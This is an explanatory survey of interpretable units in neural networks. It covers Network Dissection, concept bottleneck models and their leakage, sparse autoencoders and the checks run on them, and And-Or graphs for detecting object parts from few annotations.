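# Interpretable units in neural networks as a way to need fewer labels, exchange concepts with people and repair models

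## What are interpretable units, and what were they expected to make possible?

An interpretable unit is a component of a neural network whose activity tracks one property that people can name, such as a bird's head in a photograph, a bone spur in an x-ray or toxic language in a sentence. Most components don't track a single nameable property. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the network's answers match the examples, without requiring the intermediate results to mean anything to a person, though some do. Researchers have also designed networks to compute named properties, and built tools that extract nameable components from networks whose original components are hard to name.

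Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, argued that interpretable units would be useful as well as informative. They expected that networks could learn from very few human annotations and through exchanges with people about meaning, and that people could debug networks at the level of meaning.

### Inside an image classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resort, hangar or runway. Its design, VGG-16, is widely used.

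The basic part of any neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives from earlier neurons by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear step (often replacing negative totals with zero). The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that all take the previous layer's output as their input.

Thirteen of the layers in VGG-16 are convolutional, meaning they consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position of the image, or of the previous layer's output, so it responds to the same pattern wherever the pattern occurs. Its activations, arranged by position, form a feature map, which shows roughly where the pattern is. A layer can have hundreds of filters, and each map can have hundreds of positions. The convolutional layers are followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron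 receives the whole output of the previous layer. The last one gives a score for each scene.

Zhang and Zhu use "unit" to mean a single position on a filter's map, while Bau and colleagues use it to mean a whole filter. Bau's usage is more convenient, since a name like "airplane" would belong to the filter and not to one position on its map.

### Finding units, training them in, extracting them

The easiest way to get interpretable units is to look for them in an existing network. For each filter, Bau and colleagues marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 1%. A separate segmentation model outlined 1,825 kinds of object, part, material and colour in the same images. They named each filter after the concept whose outlines best overlapped its regions. The 512 filters in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

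Filter 150 matched "airplane", although the training data had no airplane labels. The overlap was only 9.0%, but a threshold on this one filter's activation separated airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Naming a filter is of little use if the filter doesn't affect the network's output, so Bau and colleagues also tried ablation, setting the output of chosen filters to zero and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The four filters that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without those four, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top twenty, it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

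Many units can't be named precisely, though. For *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), paid annotators looked at what activated each unit and tagged it. Only about 60% of the units in each layer got tags precise enough to keep. Units in early layers mostly responded to colours and simple elements, and those in later layers to objects and scenes.

If a network lacks a concept that somebody needs, designers can try to train it in. Zhang and Zhu describe an "interpretable CNN" (convolutional neural network) that does this without concept labels. An extra term in the training loss rewards each high-level filter for activating at a single location on images of one category and staying inactive on images of other categories. Each filter comes to respond to some object part, often an animal's head, but the designer doesn't choose which part.

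A concept bottleneck model (CBM) gives the designer that choice. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a model of the form f(g(x)), where g turns an input x into k numbers, one per named concept, and f computes the answer from those numbers alone. In the paper's x-ray task, g scored 10 clinical signs, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and f used the scores to grade knee arthritis. In its bird task, g predicted 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, and f used them to pick one of 200 species.

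Converting an ordinary network is easy. The designer resizes one layer to k neurons and adds a loss that pulls each neuron towards the true value of its concept. The cost is that the training examples need concept annotations c as well as answers y. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two halves:

- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts from x, and f separately learns to predict y from the true concepts. In use, f then receives g's imperfect predictions, which it never saw in training.
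- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's habitual mistakes.
- Joint: both learn at once, by minimising (loss on the answer) + λ × (loss on the concepts).

The weight λ sets how heavily joint training penalizes concept errors. As λ goes to 0, the concept term disappears, leaving a standard model whose k middle neurons can represent anything. As λ goes to infinity, joint training approaches the sequential scheme. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. On the birds, joint training had an error of 19.9%, compared with 24.3% for sequential training. Joint training can also alter the concepts to suit the task. One risk of this is leakage, where a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't cover.

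### The forerunners of 2009

The idea of basing a model's decision on named properties predates the CBM. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for describable traits (mustache, round jaw, eyeglasses) to help tell whether two photographs show the same person. A final classifier then compared the two lists of trait scores. On a standard benchmark, this cut the error rate by 23.92% relative to the previous best system.

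But each trait required at least 1,000 labelled examples, 65,000 in all, which Kumar and colleagues called the main bottleneck in training. Their other method scored how closely parts of a face resembled those of 60 reference people. It needed no trait labels and did slightly better, reducing the error rate by 26.34%.

In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) aimed directly at reducing the need for labels. Their system learned attributes such as shape and colour from images of some animal classes, then used lists of attributes to recognise other classes without any training images of them. The dataset has 50 classes, and ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* gives 85 attribute values per class rather than per image. Adding a new animal therefore requires 85 attribute values instead of a collection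 of photographs.

End-to-end neural networks, which learn every step from pixels to answer together, soon became more accurate than these systems. According to Koh and colleagues, this created a widespread impression that a model had to give up accuracy to base its answers on named concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

Both the 2009 trait classifiers and the CBM require somebody to choose the concepts in advance and label them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of an unchanged first network, requires neither step.

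The motive came largely from language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

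In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, an SAE takes the activations h of one layer and does two things:

- The encoder computes z = σ(Uh + b), where σ is a nonlinear step. The list z is much longer than h, and each entry of it is a latent.
- The decoder computes a reconstruction ĥ = Dz + c. Each column of D is a direction, so ĥ is a sum of directions, each scaled by its latent, plus a constant.

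Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping most of z at zero. The original sparsity rule penalizes the size of the latents, giving the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and α sets the strength of the penalty. The TopK rule instead keeps only the K largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

A dataset covers a vast number of concepts, but a single image or sentence contains only a few. A sparse code, which may use only a few entries at a time, therefore often ends up with entries that each stand for one recognisable thing. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on an aircraft classifier and found that several latents matched recognisable aircraft structures, but others were polysemantic, meaning that each stood for more than one thing.

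The dictionaries can be enormous. Shi and colleagues cite one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were ever active. They use the neutral word "latent" because an experiment has to establish whether a given entry is a feature of the original model.

SAEs also make such experiments possible. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) encode an image's activations with an SAE and change one latent, for example to suppress blue plumage. They then decode the result, add back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and check whether the predicted species changes. The original model needs no retraining.

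*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) notes that an SAE's concepts come out of training, whereas a CBM's exist beforehand. Someone still has to name each SAE latent by looking at the inputs that activate it and working out what they share. When there are millions of latents, another language model usually does this.

### Why the units should help

Zhang and Zhu call their programme "middle-to-end" learning. People start from a middle layer whose patterns already have clear meanings, and build or correct the rest from there. In end-to-end learning, by contrast, people supply inputs and final answers, and training determines everything in between.

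Reusing patterns that a network has already learned should reduce the number of annotations needed for a new task. For example, a network trained to classify animals has processed images of thousands of heads, and some of its patterns respond to heads. To build a head detector, people only have to show which patterns those are, and a few marked images can do that. Each pattern recurs across hundreds or thousands of training images, so the selection shouldn't overfit to the few marks. Zhang and Zhu report that one such method, which arranges the patterns in a hierarchy called an And-Or graph, matched or beat standard detectors at locating parts with about a sixth to a third of the part annotations.

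Much of this argument depends on pre-training, though. The network also needed labels to learn to classify animals, and any rival method that starts from the same network has the same advantage.

Interpretable units were expected to improve communication between people and models, because a statement about a unit gives a model more information than a label does. A label gives the right answer for only one image, while a person who can see what a pattern responds to can say that it has nothing to do with heads and delete it for every image at once. The model can also ask people questions. One system that Zhang and Zhu describe finds the objects that its current model fits badly and asks people about them, in an order based on expected gain. CBMs later let people make corrections while using the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite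 the value for bone spurs, and f recomputes the grade.

Zhang and Zhu illustrate debugging with a network that judges whether the person in a photograph is wearing lipstick. When researchers masked the mouth or pasted in a different one, the lipstick score hardly changed. The network relied on other parts of the face, such as the eyes, that tended to look a certain way when lipstick was present. Test accuracy can't reveal this if the test images contain the same correlation.

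A diagnosis at the level of meaning can reveal faults in a network. In the method that Zhang and Zhu describe, people write down some relations they know to hold (lipstick goes with heavy makeup and is unrelated to black hair), and the researchers look for conflicts between these and the relations they extract from the network. A conflict is a sign of a fault. In principle, somebody could then remove the pattern that causes it, but repair was mostly a forecast in 2018, and the survey covers it in much less detail than finding faults.

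### The comparison that matters

None of these arguments shows that the units themselves produce a gain. A CBM, for instance, trains on concept labels that a standard model doesn't use, and the extra labels might help even without a bottleneck. As a control for this, Koh and colleagues trained a multitask model on the same concept labels without requiring it to compute its answer from the predicted concepts alone.

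| Model | Typical error in knee grade (on a scale of 0–3) | Bird species error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Multitask, same labels, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the x-rays, the CBM is more accurate than the standard model, but its lead over the multitask model is within the variation between training runs. On the birds, the multitask model is the most accurate of the three. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from the annotations rather than the bottleneck. The argument for the bottleneck has to depend on how people can use it, since the multitask model doesn't let a user correct a concept and get a new answer.

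SAEs have the same problem. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations in which simple methods, such as prompting or an ordinary classifier on the raw activations, matched or beat SAEs at detecting and steering concepts that researchers had specified beforehand. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody specified. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) criticises many interpretability studies for lacking rigorous comparisons with alternatives. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends designing new methods only after simple baselines have failed.

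So each of the three benefits should be tested against the best method that does not use interpretable units. For learning from few annotations, that method should use the same pre-trained network and the same amount of annotation, counting concept labels as well as answers. For communication, the comparison is with people who spend the same effort labelling examples or correcting the final answer directly. For repair, it is with ordinary retraining on corrected examples or, for a language model, an instruction in the prompt.

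## Does a unit that carries a concept's name really represent that concept?

Using interpretable units to reduce labeling, exchange concepts with people and repair models depends on the units' names being accurate. If a filter named "head" also responds to tails, a head detector built from it will detect tails too, and deleting the filter will remove more than heads. How far people can trust a name depends partly on how the unit got it.

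### How Network Dissection names a filter

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the naming method that a later study used to call filter 150 "airplane". It needs images in which somebody has already marked the concepts. They merged several existing collections into one, Broden, with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. For each filter, the method works as follows:

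1. Run every image through the network and record the filter's activation at every position.
2. Set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Scale each feature map up to the size of the annotated image (the map is much coarser) and mark the region where it exceeds the threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with each concept's outlines. The score is the number of pixels they share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them, with both counts added up over the dataset.
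5. If the best-scoring concept scores above 0.04, give the filter that concept's name.

Suppose a filter's marked region has 300 pixels, the mask for "dog" has 500, and they share 60. Together they cover 300 + 500 − 60 = 740 pixels, so the score is 60/740, or about 0.08. That is twice the cut-off, so the filter is labelled a dog detector, even though 80% of its region lies outside the dog and the region misses 88% of the dog.

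*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. Even the best examples Bau and colleagues show reach only 30% overlap, and in ResNet, the most interpretable network they tested, only a small fraction of units pass 4%.

Scores are low partly because the threshold limits the marked regions to about 0.5% of the image area. If a concept covers 5% of the area, even a filter whose regions always fall on it can't score much above 0.1. A low score can therefore come from a filter that is usually right but marks only a small piece of each object, or from one that is usually wrong, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many filters get names but not which networks have more of them. This supports comparisons between networks but provides little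 evidence about any particular name.

They also showed raters 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters agreed on a meaning for 194 of 256 units. They accepted the automatic name for 71% of those units, compared with 91% for names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, largely because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early filters respond to.

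Bau and colleagues also tested whether any random mixture of filters would get a concept's name. They applied a random rotation to the 256 outputs of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So training had aligned some individual filters with human concepts, and not every unit passes the 0.04 cut-off.

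In the same experiment, the next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the rotated network gives the same answers as the original. A network can therefore lose most of its nameable units without losing any accuracy, and ordinary training does not directly favor keeping a concept in one unit. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made units much less interpretable in these tests, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

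### Training a filter to respond to one part

*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) trains the interpretable CNN with an extra loss on each filter, defined as minus the mutual information between the filter's feature maps and a set of templates. Minimizing this loss increases the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

A template is an ideal feature map. *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (2018) uses the example of a 3 by 3 map, which has nine positive templates, one for each position where the object part might be, and one negative template for images that don't contain the filter's category of object. The negative template has the same negative value everywhere. A map of L by L positions has L² + 1 templates.

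Writing X for the feature maps and T for the templates, the loss is

−I(X; T) = H(T | X) − H(T).

H(T) is the uncertainty about which template applies before looking at the map, and H(T | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A map with one sharp peak clearly fits one template, so it gives a lower loss than a map with peaks on both the head and the tail, which fits two templates about equally well. Zhang and Zhu state the assumption behind this loss, which is that a filter that activates in many places on an image is more likely to describe a texture or colour than a part.

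A filter with a single activation peak per image could still respond to the beak in one photograph and the foot in the next. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) tests for this by measuring location instability. The researchers measure the distance from a filter's strongest activation to an annotated landmark, such as the head, and compute how much that distance varies between images, relative to image size. A filter that always responds to the beak peaks at a similar distance from the head in each image, so it scores low.

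On bird photographs, interpretable versions of four network designs scored between 0.065 and 0.076. They were more stable than ordinary networks in every comparison. For networks trained on several categories, the researchers scored each ordinary filter on the category where it was most stable, which, if anything, favored the ordinary networks.

A filter can be stable without having the right name, though. The loss trains filters to have a single peak, which is close to training them directly for steadier locations. A filter could also score very well while responding to a patch between the neck and the wing that has no everyday name, so somebody still has to look at what each filter responds to.

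### Concepts spread over many units

Both methods assume that one filter is enough for one concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) dropped that assumption in *Net2Vec*, which learns a weight for every filter in a layer and represents the concept with their weighted combination. A second version allows only a few filters to have non-zero weights. According to *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), Fong and Vedaldi recommended 16 filters as the best number for explaining objects, which suggests that a single filter does not capture every object well.

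Units that respond to one thing also aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues ablated parts of trained networks and compared the damage with each part's class selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the others. In networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, the rank correlation between a feature map's selectivity and its importance was −0.428, so the more selective maps tended to matter less. Most of this effect came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

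Ablating one unit at a time can mislead, because if two units do the same job, removing either changes very little. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that this redundancy may explain why studies disagree. One group confirmed the result for single units, but selectivity looked mildly useful when the group removed many units together. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a better test, in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. The networks did not need class selectivity, and in some cases they worked better with less of it.

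Class selectivity is only a rough proxy for interpretability. A wheel detector responds to cars, buses and bicycles alike, so it scores low on selectivity even though its name is clear. These experiments also measure performance over all classes. The filters for snow and mountains mattered a great deal for recognizing ski resorts and hardly at all for the average scene, which is compatible with what Morcos and colleagues found. Still, the most readable units probably don't account for most of the network's performance.

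Researchers usually explain polysemantic units by superposition, the overlap between feature directions that motivated SAEs. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if snow produces the activations (1, 0), bicycle (−0.5, 0.87) and bread (−0.5, −0.87), which are arrows 120 degrees apart. The second neuron responds to both bicycles and bread, with opposite signs, so no single concept name fits it. The two neurons together still identify the concept, as long as only one is present. If bicycle and bread appear together, their arrows add up to (−1, 0), and the second neuron's activation is zero. Such collisions are rare when most concepts are absent from most inputs, so the network can represent more concepts than it has neurons.

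Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, add that whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on human vocabulary. They treat a concept as a set of examples, so the examples that activate a unit also form a concept, even if they include both tigers and cars and no language has a word for the combination. They cite Cammarata (2026), who argues that neurons that seem to mix unrelated things often detect one coherent pattern. This may well be right, but it doesn't help someone who needs a unit that responds only to tigers.

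Adding up all the neurons in a layer doesn't always recover a concept either. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes, which predict a concept from a weighted sum of activations, to a standard network that had never trained on concept labels. Then they compared the probes with trained bottlenecks:

| How the concepts were predicted | Typical error, knee x-ray signs | Error, bird attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
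| Linear probe on a standard network | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Trained bottleneck | about 0.53 | about 0.03 |

The comparison isn't quite even, because bottleneck training adjusts the whole network to the concept labels, while a probe learns only one set of weights. But it shows that a concept somebody needs may not be easy to read from the network.

The original attribute labels for the birds were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. Because a model can then get "black wings" right by recognizing the species, without using the wings, the bird figures alone don't show that its units represent the concepts they are named after.

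### Do sparse autoencoders find the right features?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo superposition, so one test is to create superposition artificially and see whether an SAE recovers the original features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They configured each SAE with the true number of features and the average number active.

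When all the features were equally common, an SAE with the TopK rule recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. Three other designs recovered almost none. One of them, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 features, though its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the data. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well using units that don't match the true features.

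Nobody knows in advance which concepts a real network represents, so SAE research relies on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked these tests by training deliberately restricted SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One version had fixed random decoder directions. Another had a fixed random encoder, so what activates each latent was largely set before training. A third could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

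| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start | Fixed random directions | Fixed random encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing test replaces latents to change one fact without changing related ones, for example so that the model's answers put Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. In the second test, one language model describes each latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the near-random one 0.88. The third test is to find the single latent that best detects a given concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Even fixed random directions matched the trained SAE in one setting, at 0.70. Some latents will fit a concept by chance when there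 are tens of thousands to choose from.

The near-random version still left its latents plenty of room to learn. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with an unrelated direction. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of around 0.02. The SAEs with strictly fixed parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so those tests do detect some real learning, but they are too weak to show that a particular latent deserves its name. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, and leave open whether SAEs themselves work.

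Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, propose stricter tests for image models. They start from human-annotated attributes and look for the latents that match each one. A single concept often splits across several latents, so their method builds a group one latent at a time. It takes the latent that best matches the attribute, sets aside the images that latent covers, and finds the best match for the rest, repeating until another latent no longer improves the overall match. The group counts as active if any of its latents is active.

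A match could still reflect a correlation in the data. If striped birds usually sit on branches, a branch latent will match "striped". Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped. With that change, the latents for "striped" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off.

Only these two of the measures they tried reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. That is encouraging, although an SAE with random weights is an easier baseline to beat than Korznikov's near-random one. Bigger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less well to the controlled changes, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. This fits the worry about chance matches, since a bigger dictionary has more latents to pick from.

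If an SAE uncovers features that belong to the model, training another SAE on the same model should uncover them again. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how this depends on the amount of data. They trained SAEs on activations from 5 million to 500 million tokens (pieces of text) and paired their latents one to one. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents closely matched those of the 500-million-token version after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data still reconstructed activations nearly as well, which shows, as in the artificial data, that SAEs can reconstruct well with different sets of latents.

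Ghosh and colleagues also review work on SAEs trained on the same data that differ only in their random starting values. Paulo and Belrose found that these SAEs learn substantially different latents. Other studies found, however, that the latents jointly cover similar spaces, and that those that change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. One reading is that an SAE reliably finds the region where some information lies, but divides it into latents in a partly arbitrary way.

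Better training can't fix every mismatch between a latent and a concept. In a basic ReLU SAE, the inputs that activate a latent all lie on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang and colleagues prove that one latent can single out a concept exactly only if such a boundary can separate all the concept's examples from all other inputs. Requiring several latents to be active at once allows more complicated boundaries, but this also fails if other inputs lie between the concept's examples. Hierarchies are especially difficult because a narrow concept has to be separated from the rest of the broader concept that contains it.

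### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A CBM avoids much of this uncertainty because the designer picks the concepts and the training data contain their true values. But its concept units can be highly accurate and still carry information that their names don't cover.

In a made-up example, a rule labels a knee x-ray "arthritis" if it shows bone spurs, a narrowed joint space, or both. A model has one unit for bone spurs, and any value above 0.5 counts as "present".

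| Bone spurs | Narrowed joint | Arthritis | Value of the bone-spur unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | 0.1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 |

The unit always correctly indicates whether bone spurs are present. But a value of 0.4 means "no bone spurs, narrowed joint", so the second half of the model can compute the answer from this unit alone. A radiologist who takes 0.4 as mild doubt about bone spurs misreads it, and if she corrects it to zero, she erases the information about the joint.

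In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained models on an artificial task with the same "either or both" rule. When training put moderate weight on the concepts, the first unit's values shifted with the other concept and with the answer, although its accuracy at the 0.5 threshold was essentially the same as in a model without leakage. When training put very little weight on the concepts, the unit's values resembled the answer more than the concept.

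They measure leakage by comparing what a unit reveals with what its concept would reveal. For unit ĉᵢ, concept cᵢ and answer y, the concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

In the x-ray example, suppose that each sign is present in half the patients, independently of the other. Knowing whether a patient really has bone spurs then removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer, while knowing the unit's value removes all of it, so the score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. A companion score, interconcept leakage, measures whether two units are more closely related than the two concepts really are.

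Parisini and colleagues then built pairs of models that accuracy scores can't distinguish. On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, both models in a pair predicted every concept and answer correctly. But when true concept values replaced the predicted ones, one model was as accurate as a final stage trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight test settings, the concepts-task score had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with this kind of accuracy loss. On the bird dataset the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.44 for an earlier measure.

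Giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Converting each prediction to yes or no before it reaches the second half of the model does eliminate it. In the x-ray example, 0.1 and 0.4 would both become "no".

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The objective requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other things. In principle, one unit could encode the entire image and still meet this requirement. They add a term that predicts the unit's value from the true concept alone and penalises the difference. With this term, the model incurs a penalty if it uses both 0.1 and 0.4 to mean "no bone spurs".

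Besides leaking information through its output, a concept unit can rely on the wrong input. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, masked the parts of a hummingbird photograph relevant to certain concepts. The scores of several of those concepts rose, and the CBM still named the right species. The model must have been getting the concepts from elsewhere in the image.

They also scored how the filters inside different models support each concept. The score is high when a concept's filters form a single group that is mostly about that concept. On birds, a standard CBM and a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a list of numbers instead of one, had similar concept accuracy (90.8% and 91.5%) but scored 0.50 and 0.36 on this measure. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Although the hummingbird is only one example,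 it shows that accurate concept predictions can rest on the wrong evidence.

### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers have been too quick to treat all leakage as a defect. Real concept lists are almost never complete. If a list of animal traits leaves out scales, a model that uses only the listed traits will struggle to recognize reptiles. Its builder can accept the poor accuracy or let the model use information that isn't on the list. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a similar view of extra information about the answer, but holds that it is always undesirable for one concept's unit to contain information about another concept.

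Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign under two conditions. The model's internal representation must keep any information in the image about the answer that the listed concepts don't cover. Each concept's own contribution to the answer must also stay in a separate component, so that changing the concept doesn't disturb the rest. To encourage this, training includes an extra loss for wrong answers when all the concept values are replaced by the true ones.

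One experiment used the bird task with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concept units, 500 additional unlabelled ones and the extra loss reached 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well and used them similarly. Of the five units with the largest weights for a given species, they shared 4.3 on average, compared with 4.5 for two leakage-free models that differed only in their random starting values. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

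The paper concedes that some leaky models hardly respond to corrections when the concept list is incomplete. The extra loss directly promotes only the first condition. The second tends to follow, and Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that this is because networks prefer simpler solutions. The paper also accepts that leaked information may include spurious correlations, but treats this as a problem of neural networks in general.

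The papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because both sides want a named component to contain only its concept. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage would rule out the bone-spur example, where one number carries two kinds of information. The two sides differ over whether the model may also use information that has no name. If it may, naming every concept unit correctly doesn't make the whole decision readable. The bird model with 500 unlabelled units was 26 percentage points more accurate than the one without leakage, and its 22 named concepts can't explain that gain.

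## Can object-part patterns inside an image classifier replace most part annotations?

Between 2016 and 2018, Quanshi Zhang, Song-Chun Zhu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built systems that learn to find an animal's head, or another part, from a few annotated photographs. An annotator draws a box around the head in perhaps three images, and the system has to find the head in other images of the same kind of animal. Zhang and Zhu relied largely on these experiments when they argued that interpretable units reduce the need for annotations.

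For all the main results, the researchers started with a VGG-16 network trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, then trained it further to distinguish one kind of animal from other images. They usually measured error as the distance between the predicted and true centres of the part, divided by the diagonal of the box around the whole animal. If the diagonal is 400 pixels, an error of 0.1 means the predicted centre is 40 pixels from the true one.

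### The And-Or graph

A whole filter often makes a poor head detector, because many filters in the higher layers respond to several parts, such as a horse's head and its neck. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, therefore use a smaller building block, one filter within one area of its feature map. They call it a latent pattern (unrelated to the latents of an SAE).

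They organize the patterns in an And-Or graph. An OR node in the graph chooses one of several alternatives, and an AND node combines everything below it. The graph for a sheep's head has four layers:

1. The part, "head", is an OR node. It chooses the template that best fits the image.
2. A template is one typical appearance of the part, such as a black sheep's head from the side. It is an AND node and combines its patterns.
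3. A pattern is an OR node. It chooses the best-scoring position within its area of the filter's map.
4. The single positions on the map form the bottom layer. A position scores well if the filter's activation there is strong and if it is close to where the pattern usually appears.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering*, spell out how a template combines its patterns. Its score at position p is

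Σ [Sᵤ − 5 × min(‖pᵤ + Δᵤ − p‖², 37²)],

summed over its patterns u. Sᵤ is the pattern's own score, pᵤ is where the pattern appears, and Δᵤ is the average displacement from the pattern to the part. So pᵤ + Δᵤ is the pattern's estimate of the part's centre, and the penalty grows as this estimate gets further from p, up to a cap at 37 pixels. The method chooses the p with the highest score.

Suppose an eye pattern and a nose pattern both place the centre of the head 120 pixels from the left edge of the image, while a neck pattern places it at 200. The method chooses 120, where only the neck pattern incurs a penalty, which is capped. At 200, the eye and nose patterns would each incur the capped penalty, and at 147, the average of the three estimates, all three would incur a penalty. The neck pattern's stray estimate has no effect on the answer.

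Three annotations are enough to build such a graph. The annotator picks three templates for the head and draws one box for each. The method then scores each candidate pattern from the last nine convolutional layers by adding up two kinds of evidence. On the annotated images, a good candidate activates strongly and gives an accurate estimate of the part's position. On all the images of the animal, including those without part annotations, it activates strongly near its usual position. A candidate that fits one annotated sheep but rarely appears on other sheep gets a low score. The network's weights don't change, so people can add graphs for more parts later without damaging the network.

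The result is less readable than the diagram suggests. Each template had 4,576 patterns on average. Annotators define the part and the templates, but nobody names the patterns. Some patterns represent the part's surroundings, such as the neck.

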